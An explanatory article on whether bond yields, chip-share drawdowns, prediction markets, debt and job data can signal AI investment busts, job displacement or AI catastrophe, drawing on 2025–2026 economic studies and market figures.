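# Financial and Prediction-Market Indicators of AI Risk

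## AI risks and the indicators proposed for them

Governments, investors and AI researchers look to financial and economic data for early signs of danger from artificial intelligence. An indicator is a regularly observed number that people read as a sign of a risk they cannot observe directly. The usual indicators are bond yields, share prices, prediction-market odds, company funding and debt, and job counts. They relate to quite different dangers, and the same number can look reassuring or alarming depending on what it is compared with.

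Whether a chip-stock index is a warning depends on the risk in question. The PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index, which tracks 30 chip companies, closed at 9,626.80 on 2 December 2026, 35.9% above its level at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop*, 2026). That close was also about 34% below the record of 14,634.72 set on 22 June (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, 2026), because the index had more than doubled in under six months and then lost a third of its value. Anyone worried that the AI boom will collapse would look at the fall from the peak, which economists call a drawdown. Someone worried about the speed of AI development might find the annual gain more troubling, since it reflects the money going into computing power.

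### An investment bust, lost jobs and catastrophe

An investment bust is a large, lasting fall in the value and funding of AI companies and their suppliers. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) modelled a case in which AI profits disappoint and investors lose confidence. Global growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). The IMF stressed that this was a scenario, not a forecast, and did not estimate its probability.

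Displacement is the loss of jobs or hiring because AI does the work. The IMF's managing director, Georgieva (2026), writes in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that roughly 40% of jobs worldwide and about 60% in advanced economies are exposed to AI. Exposure is a loose measure of displacement, because Georgieva counts jobs that AI improves along with jobs that it downgrades or eliminates (remarks carried by the Associated Press in Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). So far Georgieva sees no apparent effect on the job market as a whole, although employers' demand for workers in the most exposed Asia-Pacific occupations has dropped by about 10%.

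An AI catastrophe is mass harm, up to human extinction, from AI misuse or loss of control over AI systems. No statistical office tracks it. Financial regulators mostly discuss it indirectly. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) refers to recent incidents that illustrate how hard AI agents are to align and control, but focuses on what such agents could do to banks and payment systems.

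The same piece of news can raise some of these risks and lower others. Suppose an AI company releases a model that can do a week of an accountant's work without supervision. Customers will pay for it, so the company's revenue is more likely to cover the cost of its data centres, and an investment bust becomes less likely. Displacement becomes more likely, because an accounting firm can manage with fewer accountants. The risk of catastrophe also rises, because the skills that let the model work alone for a week may help an attacker, or make the system harder to stop if it pursues something its makers did not intend. Axios' *AI bubble fears leave Wall Street at odds with workers* (2025) calls job displacement "the opposite of bubbly", because companies that cut their wage bills can increase their profits enough to justify their high valuations.

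The pattern has exceptions. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warned that a sharp market correction could come even if AI delivers its productivity gains, because competition may hold down the profits of the firms that sell it. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), which uses several methods to assess whether AI is in a financial bubble, similarly warns, based on history, that investors can put too much capital into a technology even when it transforms the economy. The risks can also rise together. Georgieva lists unsettling incidents with advanced models among the events that could dent confidence in markets. In that case, a safety failure would first appear in the data as a fall in share prices.

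In February 2026 investors seemed to fear two of these outcomes at once. *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026) describes them selling shares in insurance brokers, wealth managers and logistics firms because AI might replace those businesses, and in Microsoft and Amazon because AI spending might never pay off. Julia Wang of Nomura said "those two things can't be true at the same time," but they can if the IMF is right about competition. AI could ruin the brokers and still earn its builders very little, with most of the gain going to customers through lower prices.

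### The families of indicator

One proposed indicator is the real yield, the annual return on a bond after inflation. In the United States, investors measure it using inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS). The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real yields should rise if people expect transformative AI, meaning AI with a large, lasting effect on living standards or on human survival. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later or doubt they will be alive, so borrowers must offer higher yields to attract savings. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) makes the same argument and notes that it applies even to assets with no direct connection to AI. Real yields can also rise for a more ordinary reason. The Bank of England suggests that AI companies' demand for capital may be pushing up real interest rates worldwide.

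Falls in the share prices of AI developers and chip makers are the most familiar sign of an investment bust. The share prices of firms whose work AI might take over, such as software companies, are a possible sign of displacement, though experts do not agree on which way they should move. After software shares had fallen by a third from their peak, the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reported a poll of finance specialists on whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services would substantially cut the value of firms with many white-collar staff. Weighted by confidence, 61% of the answers were "uncertain", 29% disagreed and 10% agreed.

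A high price for AI shares may partly reflect workers' fear of losing their income to AI. In the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economist Andrew Chen, workers buy AI shares as insurance because the shares would pay off just when wages collapse. If the chance of such a collapse is 1% per period, AI shares in the model have roughly twice the price-to-dividend ratio of other shares. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen warns that a later proposition, about households blocking AI development, is incorrect as written. The insurance motive is an older idea in finance and does not depend on that proposition.

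On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, such as one dollar if a government declares an AI-related emergency before a given date. Written rules called resolution criteria determine whether the contract pays. Unlike a bond or share, such a contract can be tied directly to a danger.

Funding and debt figures record the money AI companies raise, earn and owe. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, and puts their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Job counts cover employment, vacancies and announced layoffs. Some are broken down by occupation so that analysts can compare work AI does well with work it does badly.

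| Indicator | What it observes | How often it appears | Risk it bears on | Direction if that risk rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term real yields | Return after inflation on government bonds | Every trading day | AI catastrophe | Up, but expected fast growth also pushes them up |
| Shares of AI companies and chip makers | Price of a claim on their future profits | Continuously in trading hours | Investment bust | Down |
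| Shares of firms whose work AI could do | Price of a claim on their future profits | Continuously in trading hours | Displacement | Disputed: down if AI takes their customers, up if it cuts their wage bills |
| Prediction-market contracts | Price of a fixed payment if a stated event happens | Continuously | Whichever risk the contract names | Up, if the contract pays on the harmful event |
| Funding and revenue | Money that AI companies raise and earn | Quarterly accounts; funding rounds as firms announce them | Investment bust | Down |
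| Debt | Money that AI companies and their suppliers owe | Quarterly accounts; bond sales as they occur | Investment bust | Up |
| Job counts | Employment, vacancies and layoffs | Mostly monthly | Displacement | Employment and vacancies down, layoffs up |

Three of the seven rows cover indicators specific to an investment bust, more than for any other risk. Only real yields and prediction markets relate at all directly to AI catastrophe, and a rise in yields would not show whether investors expected great wealth or catastrophe.

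### Prices that look ahead and counts that look back

Share prices, yields and prediction contracts reflect people's guesses about what will happen, while revenue, debt and employment figures measure what has already happened, so the two kinds of indicator can diverge sharply. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 was 103% higher than a year earlier, as EconoTimes reported, at a time when the chip index was far below its June peak. The revenue came from orders that customers had placed earlier, whereas the share prices depended on orders that they might place in 2027 and after.

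Indicators also differ in timing. A leading indicator tends to change before the event of interest, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Forward-looking prices tend to lead and counts tend to lag, with exceptions. If investors fail to see a disaster coming, prices fall on the day it happens and give no warning. Debt is a count of past borrowing, but it can build up years before a bust. Vacancies often fall before employment does, because a firm can stop hiring long before it dismisses anyone. An indicator may also lead one risk and lag another. A drop in AI shares might come before a wider recession, but it would already be part of an investment bust.

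Analysts need past events to test whether an indicator gives advance warning. There have been many stock market crashes to test against, and the displacement of workers by earlier machines is an imperfect guide to displacement by AI. There is no record of an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction, and there can never be one, so any claim that an indicator would warn of one in advance has to rest on theory. The lack of a record also makes it much harder to choose a threshold, the level at which an indicator counts as a warning.

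### Why markets might know, and why they might not

The theory is usually the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can reliably earn unusual profits by trading on it. Suppose one trader has heard that a data-centre builder is cancelling orders, another has tested the newest model and found it disappointing, and a third knows that electricity contracts are running late. Each buys or sells accordingly and moves the price a little, so the price combines their information without anyone having to collect it. Anyone who spots a mistake in the price can make money by trading against it. Chow and colleagues rely on this theory when they call financial markets "highly effective information aggregators".

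The correction works only if someone who knows better can trade, has enough money to move the price and can expect to collect. Each condition may fail for AI risk. The law restricts company insiders from trading on unpublished knowledge, and some of the most relevant facts about AI systems are unpublished. A trader who is right about an event twenty years away must tie up capital for much of that time and may run out of it first. Trading on unlikely, extreme outcomes is also thin. At the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues (2015), in *Market-Based Probabilities*, estimated the odds of large price changes from options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell at a price fixed in advance. They found so little trading at the extremes that they had to extrapolate, and they conceded that policymakers usually care most about that part of the range.

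Prices may also react strongly to minor news. Wittenstein and Vlastelica recount that during the sell-off of February 2026, a press release from a former karaoke company with quarterly revenue below $2 million sank the shares of logistics firms. Investors seem to have had only a vague idea of what these firms would be worth in an economy full of AI, so a small piece of news changed their estimates a lot. A defender of efficient markets could argue instead that the release drew attention to a real threat, but this seems less likely.

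*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) is a more systematic test. Shen sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risk from 2016 to 2025 by type of harm, then measured how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in each type of news. If investors believe they cannot reduce a type of risk by holding many different shares, the shares most exposed to it should earn a different average return. Shen found a reliable effect only for news about misinformation, where the most sensitive shares earned about half a percentage point more per month than the least sensitive, but the peaks in that news mostly reflected AI regulation. There was no reliable effect for news about malicious use or for a category that combined job losses with environmental harm. The category for AI safety failures did not produce a usable news series, so the study did not test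 loss of control. Investors may also be aware of a risk that shows no effect, because a danger that threatened every company equally would give them no reason to prefer one share over another.

### Probability and the value of money

A market price depends on both how likely an event is and how much investors would value the money if it happened, so even a perfectly informed market's prices would not simply be probabilities. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a household that may pay a lot to insure against a flood it thinks highly unlikely, because it would badly need the money afterwards.

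Take a contract that pays one dollar if AI causes mass unemployment within a year, and ignore interest. Everybody agrees that the probability is 10%. An extra dollar would be worth three times as much to the typical investor in the bad year as in a normal one, because that investor would be poorer. The price weights each outcome by its probability and by the value of money in it:

price = (0.10 × 3) / (0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.30 / 1.20 = $0.25

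A newspaper would report a 25% chance of mass unemployment even though no trader put the chance above 10%. The factor of three is within the range economists use. In Chen's model, the upheaval cuts household consumption by a quarter, and the assumed risk aversion makes an extra dollar worth 3.2 times as much as it would have been without the loss.

By contrast, the price understates the probability of events that make people rich. If the contract paid out in an AI boom that left money worth a third as much to its holders, the same 10% belief would produce a price of under 4 cents. A price of 25 cents could therefore reflect a true belief of 10%, 25% or 50%, depending on whether the event would leave investors poorer, unaffected or richer. For a narrow question, such as which company will release the next leading model, money is worth about the same either way, so the price should be close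 to the traders' belief. The gap between price and belief grows with the size of the event, so it is widest for the events that matter most here.

Central bankers face a milder form of this problem. The Federal Reserve economist D'Amico told MNI that nobody should take raw interest-rate futures prices "at face value", since they combine what traders expect with the extra return they demand for bearing risk. Feldman and colleagues view this mixture more favourably, arguing that policymakers should care more about outcomes in which people are desperate for resources, and that market prices already give those outcomes more weight. They accept that these weights may forecast poorly. Their argument suits a regulator deciding how much to spend on protection, but it is little help to someone who wants to know how likely the danger is.

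In the limiting case of human extinction, a contract that pays out on the event should trade at about zero however probable the event is, because no investor would be alive to spend the money. Real yields do not depend on such a payout. People who expect extinction can save less and spend more beforehand, and if enough of them do, interest rates rise before the event.

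## The case for interest rates as a measure of expected upheaval from AI

The argument for watching interest rates is that people save less when they expect to be much richer or dead, which raises real yields. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this argument to economic growth of more than 30% a year and to human extinction. Long-term real yields should rise as soon as investors start to expect either outcome, perhaps decades before it happens.

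Chow and colleagues prefer yields to share prices for this purpose because hopes of fast growth and fear of extinction push yields in the same direction. The hopes might raise share prices while the fear lowered them, so the stock market could stay flat even if both were strong.

### The interest-rate equation

A household can spend one more dollar this year or lend it for a year at the real interest rate r. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth C^(−γ) to a household whose consumption is C, where γ (gamma) measures how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. Doubling the household's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

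The household is indifferent between spending and lending when the dollar is worth as much today as its repayment is worth next year:

C₀^(−γ) = (1 + r) × e^(−ρ) × e^(−m) × E[C₁^(−γ)]

C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next. Impatience, ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later. The yearly risk of extinction is m, and E[ ] is the average over possible outcomes if humanity survives. If the right-hand side were larger, households would lend more and drive r down until the two sides matched.

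Now let consumption grow by a fraction x, so that C₁ = C₀(1 + x), and divide both sides by C₀^(−γ):

1 = (1 + r) × e^(−ρ−m) × E[(1 + x)^(−γ)]

When x is small, (1 + x)^(−γ) is close to 1 − γx + ½γ(γ+1)x². Call the expected growth rate g and its standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain growth is, σ (sigma). The average of x is g, and the average of x² is roughly σ², because g² is tiny at ordinary growth rates. Substituting these and taking logarithms gives

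r ≈ ρ + m + γg − ½γ(γ+1)σ²

Impatience, extinction risk and expected growth all raise the real interest rate. Uncertainty lowers it, because a loss of income hurts more than an equal gain helps, and people save to protect themselves. (Chow and colleagues fold m into ρ and define g as average growth in the logarithm of consumption, which changes the last term to ½γ²σ².)

Suppose that ρ is 1% and γ is 1, and ignore σ. With growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. Two quite different changes in belief would double it:

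- Growth of 5%, no extinction risk: 1% + 0% + 5% = 6%
- Growth of 2%, a 3% yearly risk of extinction: 1% + 3% + 2% = 6%

An analyst who saw only the 6% yield could not tell which scenario investors expected. With growth of 30%, the same assumptions give a real rate of 31%. Chow and colleagues first published the argument in a January 2023 blog post, where they noted that no real rate in their data had ever exceeded 5%. The US 30-year real yield had ended 2022 at 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the bond market was badly wrong.

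That conclusion is strongest against people who are nearly certain that AI will soon transform the world, and much weaker against people who merely think it quite possible. A 10% chance of extinction within 30 years is about 0.35% a year, so it adds only 0.35 percentage points, or 35 basis points, to the 30-year yield. A 10% chance of limitless wealth adds about the same, because a bond can lose no more than the tenth of its value that came from those futures. Even a 50% chance of extinction over the 30 years adds only 2.3 points. Bond yields move by 35 basis points for many ordinary reasons, so investors could believe there is a 10% chance of either outcome without leaving a recognisable trace in the yield.

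In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin said that growth of 5% a year would be "astounding" but conceded that it would be hard to detect from interest rates. Halperin thinks the method is useful for ruling out the most extreme scenario on a short horizon.

The link between growth and yields also depends on growth making extra money less valuable, and Chow and colleagues discuss models in which it does not. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', a boom that enriches everyone equally leaves them as keen to save as before. If AI keeps inventing things worth buying, a rich person in the future may want another dollar as much as a poor person does now. In these models, yields would not rise in anticipation of a boom, but they would still rise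 if people feared extinction.

### Evidence from growth forecasts and from people facing early death

Chow and colleagues checked whether yields follow expected growth by comparing ten-year growth forecasts for 89 countries, from the survey firm Consensus Economics, with ten-year real yields. They subtracted an estimate of each government's default risk from the yields. Some governments sell inflation-linked bonds, which give a real yield directly. For the others, the economists subtracted forecast inflation from the ordinary yield.

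Among countries with inflation-linked bonds, real yields were about 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point of expected growth. The cruder measure gave about 0.2 points. Chow and colleagues put more trust in comparisons of changes, which remove lasting differences between countries. They ran twelve, over periods from a few months to five years, and found a positive relationship in every one, averaging 0.53 points of yield for each point of growth.

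Earlier studies often found a weak or even negative relationship between real interest rates and growth. Chow and colleagues attribute this to how those studies estimated expected inflation, usually by extrapolating from past inflation, and to their mixing of short and long horizons. A central bank that raises interest rates slows the economy for a year or two, so high rates go with low growth over that period, but the effect should fade over ten years or more.

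Their findings are reasonable evidence that the γg term is real, but a poor basis for predicting how transformative AI would affect yields. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in changes in yields. The economists also excluded as outliers any jumps of more than half a percentage point in expected growth between one survey and the next, though they report that the results keep the same signs when these jumps are included. A move from 2% growth to 30% would be a jump of 28 points. If the average slope of 0.53 held for a change that large, real yields would rise by about 15 points, roughly half what the textbook calibration predicts, but no country in the data has had a change in expected growth anywhere near that size.

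There are no direct data for the extinction term, so Chow and colleagues use evidence from people who learned that their own lives would be longer or shorter than they had thought. After a new AIDS therapy became available in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect shorter lives. But when only one person expects to die early, the economy still has many other savers, and Chow and colleagues accept that such cases need not move interest rates at all.

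### Bond yields around the release of new AI models

A more direct approach is to look at how yields change when investors learn something new about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; earlier drafts were titled *Pricing Transformative AI*) is an event study, which compares price changes around chosen dates with changes at other times. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi chose government bonds because, if yields move on AI news, investors have presumably changed their expectations about more than the profits of a few companies.

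Yields fell by an average of more than 10 basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for at least six weeks after a model's release. The decline tended to begin 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers often had early access to the models.

Thirty dates is a small sample for a market that also reacts to inflation, wars and central banks, so Andrews and Farboodi used tests designed for small samples. In the first, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and counted how often the random dates produced a move in yields as large as the real ones did. Because this test could mislead if AI companies time their releases in response to one another, they ran another that kept the real dates and shifted the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. For this second test, they had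 to drop the releases after 7 July 2025 because they had too little later data.

They also sorted the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. Its users predict when the first general AI system will appear. The median forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, suggesting faster progress than people had expected, and later around the time of 13. The table gives the p-value for each group, which is the probability of a change in yields at least as large as the one observed if the releases had no effect. Each p-value accounts for the number of different bonds the economists tested.

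| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecasts moved closer | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Forecasts moved closer | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecasts moved away | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Forecasts moved away | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

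At the usual 0.05 significance level, the evidence is good for the releases that brought AGI forecasts closer, at least in the shorter window, but thin for all the releases over the longer window. Yields still fell around the faster-progress releases when Andrews and Farboodi removed any one, two or three dates. This check matters because GPT-4 came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which moved bond yields for reasons unrelated to AI. Share prices responded much less, and neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia moved in a clearly unusual way around the releases.

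The theory does not easily explain the fall in yields. If a better AI model makes investors expect faster growth or fear extinction more, yields should rise. In the equation, a fall requires lower expected growth, a lower risk of extinction or more uncertainty. (A lower chance of a world so rich that money no longer matters has the same effect in the equation as a lower risk of extinction.) Andrews and Farboodi tried to separate these causes by looking at yields on loans that start ten years from now. In their model, uncertainty about AI's lasting effect on growth compounds over time, so it should lower yields more on longer loans. They found almost no such pattern, only a uniform drop of 0.098 percentage points per release.

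With γ set to 2, that drop means that the average release cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or, alternatively, cut the yearly probability of extinction or limitless wealth by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the cuts in probability add up to 2.93 points, so unless other news had been raising the probability in between, investors must have started in late 2022 with a yearly probability of about 3% or more. It is hard to believe that the bond market held such a view before most investors had heard of ChatGPT. Andrews and Farboodi call the magnitudes surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

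### A price ratio that extinction cannot change

Andrews and Farboodi have another way to test whether beliefs about extreme outcomes explain the falls, and it does not require a value for γ. They compare two government bonds that mature on the same day: an ordinary Treasury bond, which pays a fixed number of dollars, and a TIPS bond, whose payment rises with inflation. Both will be worthless if, by then, humanity is extinct or everyone is so rich that money has stopped mattering. A change in the chance of either outcome must therefore change both prices in the same proportion.

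Suppose the ordinary bond costs 60 cents, the TIPS bond costs 75 cents, and investors see a 90% chance of reaching the maturity date without extinction. If they raise that estimate to 95%, both prices rise by a factor of 95/90, to about 63.3 and 79.2 cents, and the ratio between them stays at 0.8.

Ordinary Treasury bonds gained value relative to TIPS around the releases at maturities of nine years and more, though the result is only marginally significant for some of those maturities. So changes in the perceived chance of extinction or limitless wealth cannot be the whole explanation. They could still be part of it, because a simultaneous fall in expected inflation would by itself raise the relative value of ordinary Treasuries. Andrews and Farboodi think long-run inflation expectations probably did fall.

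### Open and closed models

The pattern changes with a broader set of models. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) examined 47 models released between late 2022 and 2025. Their makers kept 24 of them private (closed models) and let anyone download and modify the other 23 (open-weight models). In the 15 trading days on either side of a release, long-term Treasury yields fell by about 10 basis points for the typical closed model and rose by about 10 for the typical open one. Across all 47 models, the net change was roughly zero.

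The falls and rises in yields largely cancel, which makes the problem of implausible totals much smaller. But they create another problem for using yields to gauge AI progress. Open and closed models rely on similar technology, and Metaculus forecasts moved in similar ways around both. If yields tracked beliefs about how soon transformative AI will arrive, they should also have moved in the same direction around both.

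Björkegren offers several possible reasons for the rise in yields around open models. Open models might spread the gains from AI more widely, or lead more firms to borrow to build their own systems. Some commentators also think open models are more dangerous because users can remove their safeguards, so the rise in yields could reflect a greater fear of extinction. The dates might also have coincided with other news. The evidence is stronger for the fall around closed models and for the gap between the two groups. In some tests, the rise around open models is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

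The two studies also disagree about the role of forecasts. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the expected date of general AI closer and those that pushed it back. Andrews and Farboodi's strongest result depends on that distinction. When they later added 14 open releases from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the releases that brought the expected date closer, but the result was less significant. With samples this small, the results can depend on which models count as major, and neither study yet supports a rule such as "yields fall when AI improves".

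### Other reasons for yields to fall on good AI news

The simple equation treats the whole economy as one household. Several economists have dropped that assumption and found ways that AI could speed up growth while lowering yields.

Caleb Maresca of New York University models an AI boom with unequal gains. In the model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the yield on safe assets falls to nearly zero. AI shifts wealth towards people who own shares and other risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds gain little from the boom, and their wages may lose value, so they expect to consume less and want to save more.

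Chow and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They argued that asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth, so even if only a small elite became very rich, its wish to spend early would dominate. They added that growth of 30% a year could hardly happen without benefiting most people. The dispute depends on who sets bond prices. Chow and colleagues are probably right if the future winners from AI trade freely in bonds, but Maresca is probably right if those winners keep nearly everything in shares and leave bonds to worried wage earners. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), also starts from reasonable assumptions but reaches the opposite conclusion about rates. In its model, households race to build up wealth before AI arrives, and interest rates rise well ahead of any breakthrough.

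Andrews and Farboodi also discuss a savings glut as an explanation for lower yields, an idea they take from Ricardo Caballero. Rich households save a larger share of their income than poor ones, so if an AI boom mostly enriches people who are already rich, total savings rise and savers accept lower yields. Unlike Maresca's explanation, this one doesn't require anyone to expect to be poorer. The low rates may in turn help keep AI share prices high.

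Another possibility is that AI makes government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending. They estimate from official budget projections that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt. If investors fully priced this in, ordinary Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points. In the earlier sample of 17 AI releases that they used, ten-year yields fell by about 9 basis points over the fifteen days around a release, which a very small improvement in expected growth could explain.

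The main risk to this theory, as Kung and colleagues admit, is that Congress might use the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003. The cost of insuring against default by the US government should fall if investors think its debt has become safer, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that cost around the releases. This isn't decisive, because Kung and colleagues expect most of the fall in yields to come from lower expected inflation and a smaller reward for holding long-term debt, neither of which default insurance covers. Lower expected inflation cannot explain why TIPS yields also fell, though, because TIPS already protect their owners from inflation.

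Another explanation matters more for anyone who wants to use yields as a warning of AI catastrophe. AI could cause mass harm well short of extinction, and a government that survived could keep paying its debts. Bonds would then work as insurance, because they would pay out when people badly needed money. With γ equal to 1, as before, consider a 1% chance each year of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption. An extra dollar would be worth twice as much after the disaster, so the average value of next year's dollar rises by about 1%, and the real interest rate falls by about one percentage point. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises the rate by one point. If investors thought the two equally likely, the effects would cancel and the yield would not move.

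Chow and colleagues accept that disasters humanity survives probably lower real rates, and they restrict their claim to extinction. The restriction is logically sound, but it makes the indicator much less useful. If yields fall after an alarming AI incident, a reader cannot know whether investors have become less worried or are buying bonds as insurance against a survivable disaster.

None of these explanations easily accounts for why yields fall on news of faster progress but don't rise on news of slower progress. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the "slower" releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those releases and 1.3 points around the others. Most of those increases came in 2022 and 2023, before the forecast was too close to certainty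 to rise much further.

### The rise in real yields in 2026

The falls around model releases happened while real yields were rising overall. In the March 2026 interview with the Mercatus Center, Halperin put the American 30-year real yield at 2.75% and called it the highest in 20 or 25 years, though still within historical norms. It had peaked at 2.78% a few days earlier and was 2.73% in May, according to ConvexTrade's *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026). The ten-year real yield was 2.36% on 13 July, up from 2.06% a year earlier, according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate (I:10YRTR)* (2026).

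Ordinary yields rose again in September. Phillips (2026), in *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*, reported on 24 September that the 30-year Treasury yield had reached its highest level since 2004, and attributed the rise to fear of inflation. On the same day, the economist Menzie Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, charted ten-year yields since late February and found that most of their increase had been in real yields. Higher expected inflation therefore cannot directly account for much of that increase, but it can still contribute indirectly, because investors who expect the central bank to raise interest rates in response will demand a higher real yield.

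The 30-year real yield rose by about 1.15 percentage points between the end of 2022 and March 2026, and what this implies about AI depends on the cause. If the whole rise came from fear of extinction, investors had added about 1.15 percentage points to the yearly risk, or roughly a 29% chance over 30 years. If it all came from expected growth, with γ at 1, they expected the economy to grow 1.15 points faster every year for three decades. Neither reading is likely, since more ordinary causes could explain the rise. Even at 2.75%, the yield was slightly below the 3% that the worked example gives for a world with 2% growth and no transformative AI.

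One of those ordinary causes is AI companies' demand for capital, which pushes yields up even if nobody expects extinction or explosive growth. Halperin thinks this is probably happening already, and mentions a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. A rise in yields for this reason would be relevant to the risk of an investment bust, because it would reflect how heavily the industry had come to depend on debt.

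The economist Robin Brooks blames government deficits instead. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, Brooks (2026) divides the American economy into households, companies, banks and government, and asks which of them save more than they invest. During the technology boom of the early 2000s, companies outside finance went from net savers to net borrowers. In the current boom, they were still net savers in the first quarter of 2026, and the government was absorbing the other sectors' savings.

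The figures show that the government is the bigger borrower, but they do not establish what caused the rise. A company that stops lending out its spare cash and spends it on data centres instead reduces the supply of savings, even if it never becomes a net borrower. The data also end in March, before much of the year's AI borrowing.

Brooks (2026) later used a sharper test in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*. AI shares fell steeply in early November 2026, as investors worried after the midterm elections about tighter rules for data centres. Brooks reasoned that if the AI boom had been holding up long-term yields, those yields should have fallen with the shares. Two-year and ten-year yields dipped, but the yield that investors demand for a ten-year loan starting ten years from now did not. Brooks concluded that the long-term rise came from growing worry about public debt.

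This is useful evidence against the idea that excitement about AI drives long yields, but it covers only one week. An election may change the outlook for the deficit as well as for data centres. In the same week the government reported 165,000 new jobs, when forecasters had expected 70,000, and strong employment figures usually push yields up. Companies that have already signed contracts for data centres must keep borrowing whatever happens to their share prices. And if Caballero is right about the savings glut, a fall in AI shares leaves rich households with less to invest in bonds, which would push yields up while weaker demand for loans pushed them down.

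Deficits remain the better-supported explanation for the rise in rates. Properly testing the AI explanation would require many days of AI news, with news about deficits and employment removed, as Andrews and Farboodi tried to do for the releases they studied. Their sample ends in December 2025, two months before the start of the rise that Chinn charted.

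## The case for share-price falls as a measure of an AI investment bust

Share prices have a much more direct link to an investment bust than bond yields have to an AI catastrophe, because a fall in the value of AI companies is part of the bust itself. A fall in their funding often follows, because companies find it harder to raise money by selling shares when the shares are cheap. The usual measure of the fall is the drawdown:

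D = 1 − P / (highest earlier P)

P is the current price, and D is zero whenever the price sets a new record. The PHLX Semiconductor index closed at 9,362.48 on 4 December 2026, according to Ehsan, and its record close was 14,634.72, on 22 June. This gives

D = 1 − 9,362.48 / 14,634.72 = 0.360, or 36.0%

From there, the index would have to rise by 56% to get back to its record.

Anyone can look up the two prices needed to calculate a fall for free on any trading day, and two people who agree on the index will get the same answer. Closing prices are available more often than revenue figures, which companies report only once a quarter, and they are almost always final, unlike job counts, which statisticians revise months later. The calculation also doesn't require an estimate of what AI shares ought to be worth, which investors disagree about widely. At least one prediction-market contract already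 uses chip-share drawdowns.

The drawdown depends heavily on the height of the peak. The chip index first closed above 10,000 on 23 April, at 10,078.57, and then rose another 45% in two months. The close on 4 December was only 7% below the April one, so most of the drawdown erased gains less than eight months old. Someone who had bought at the end of 2025 was still 32% ahead. The formula also leaves out duration. A bust has to last, but a 36% drawdown counts the same on its first day as after two years.

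### What usually follows a steep rise

A drawdown measures a fall that has already happened, so analysts who want a warning look at the price rise that came before it. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) tested Nobel laureate Eugene Fama's view that nobody has found a reliable way to identify bubbles. Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline".

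The economists searched the returns of American industries from 1926 to 2014 for run-ups. An industry had a run-up if its shares returned at least 100% over two years and beat the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a return of at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries merely recovering from a slump. They defined a crash as a drawdown of 40% or more at any point in the following two years. They defined a boom as a further return of at least 40% above the interest on government bills over the same period.

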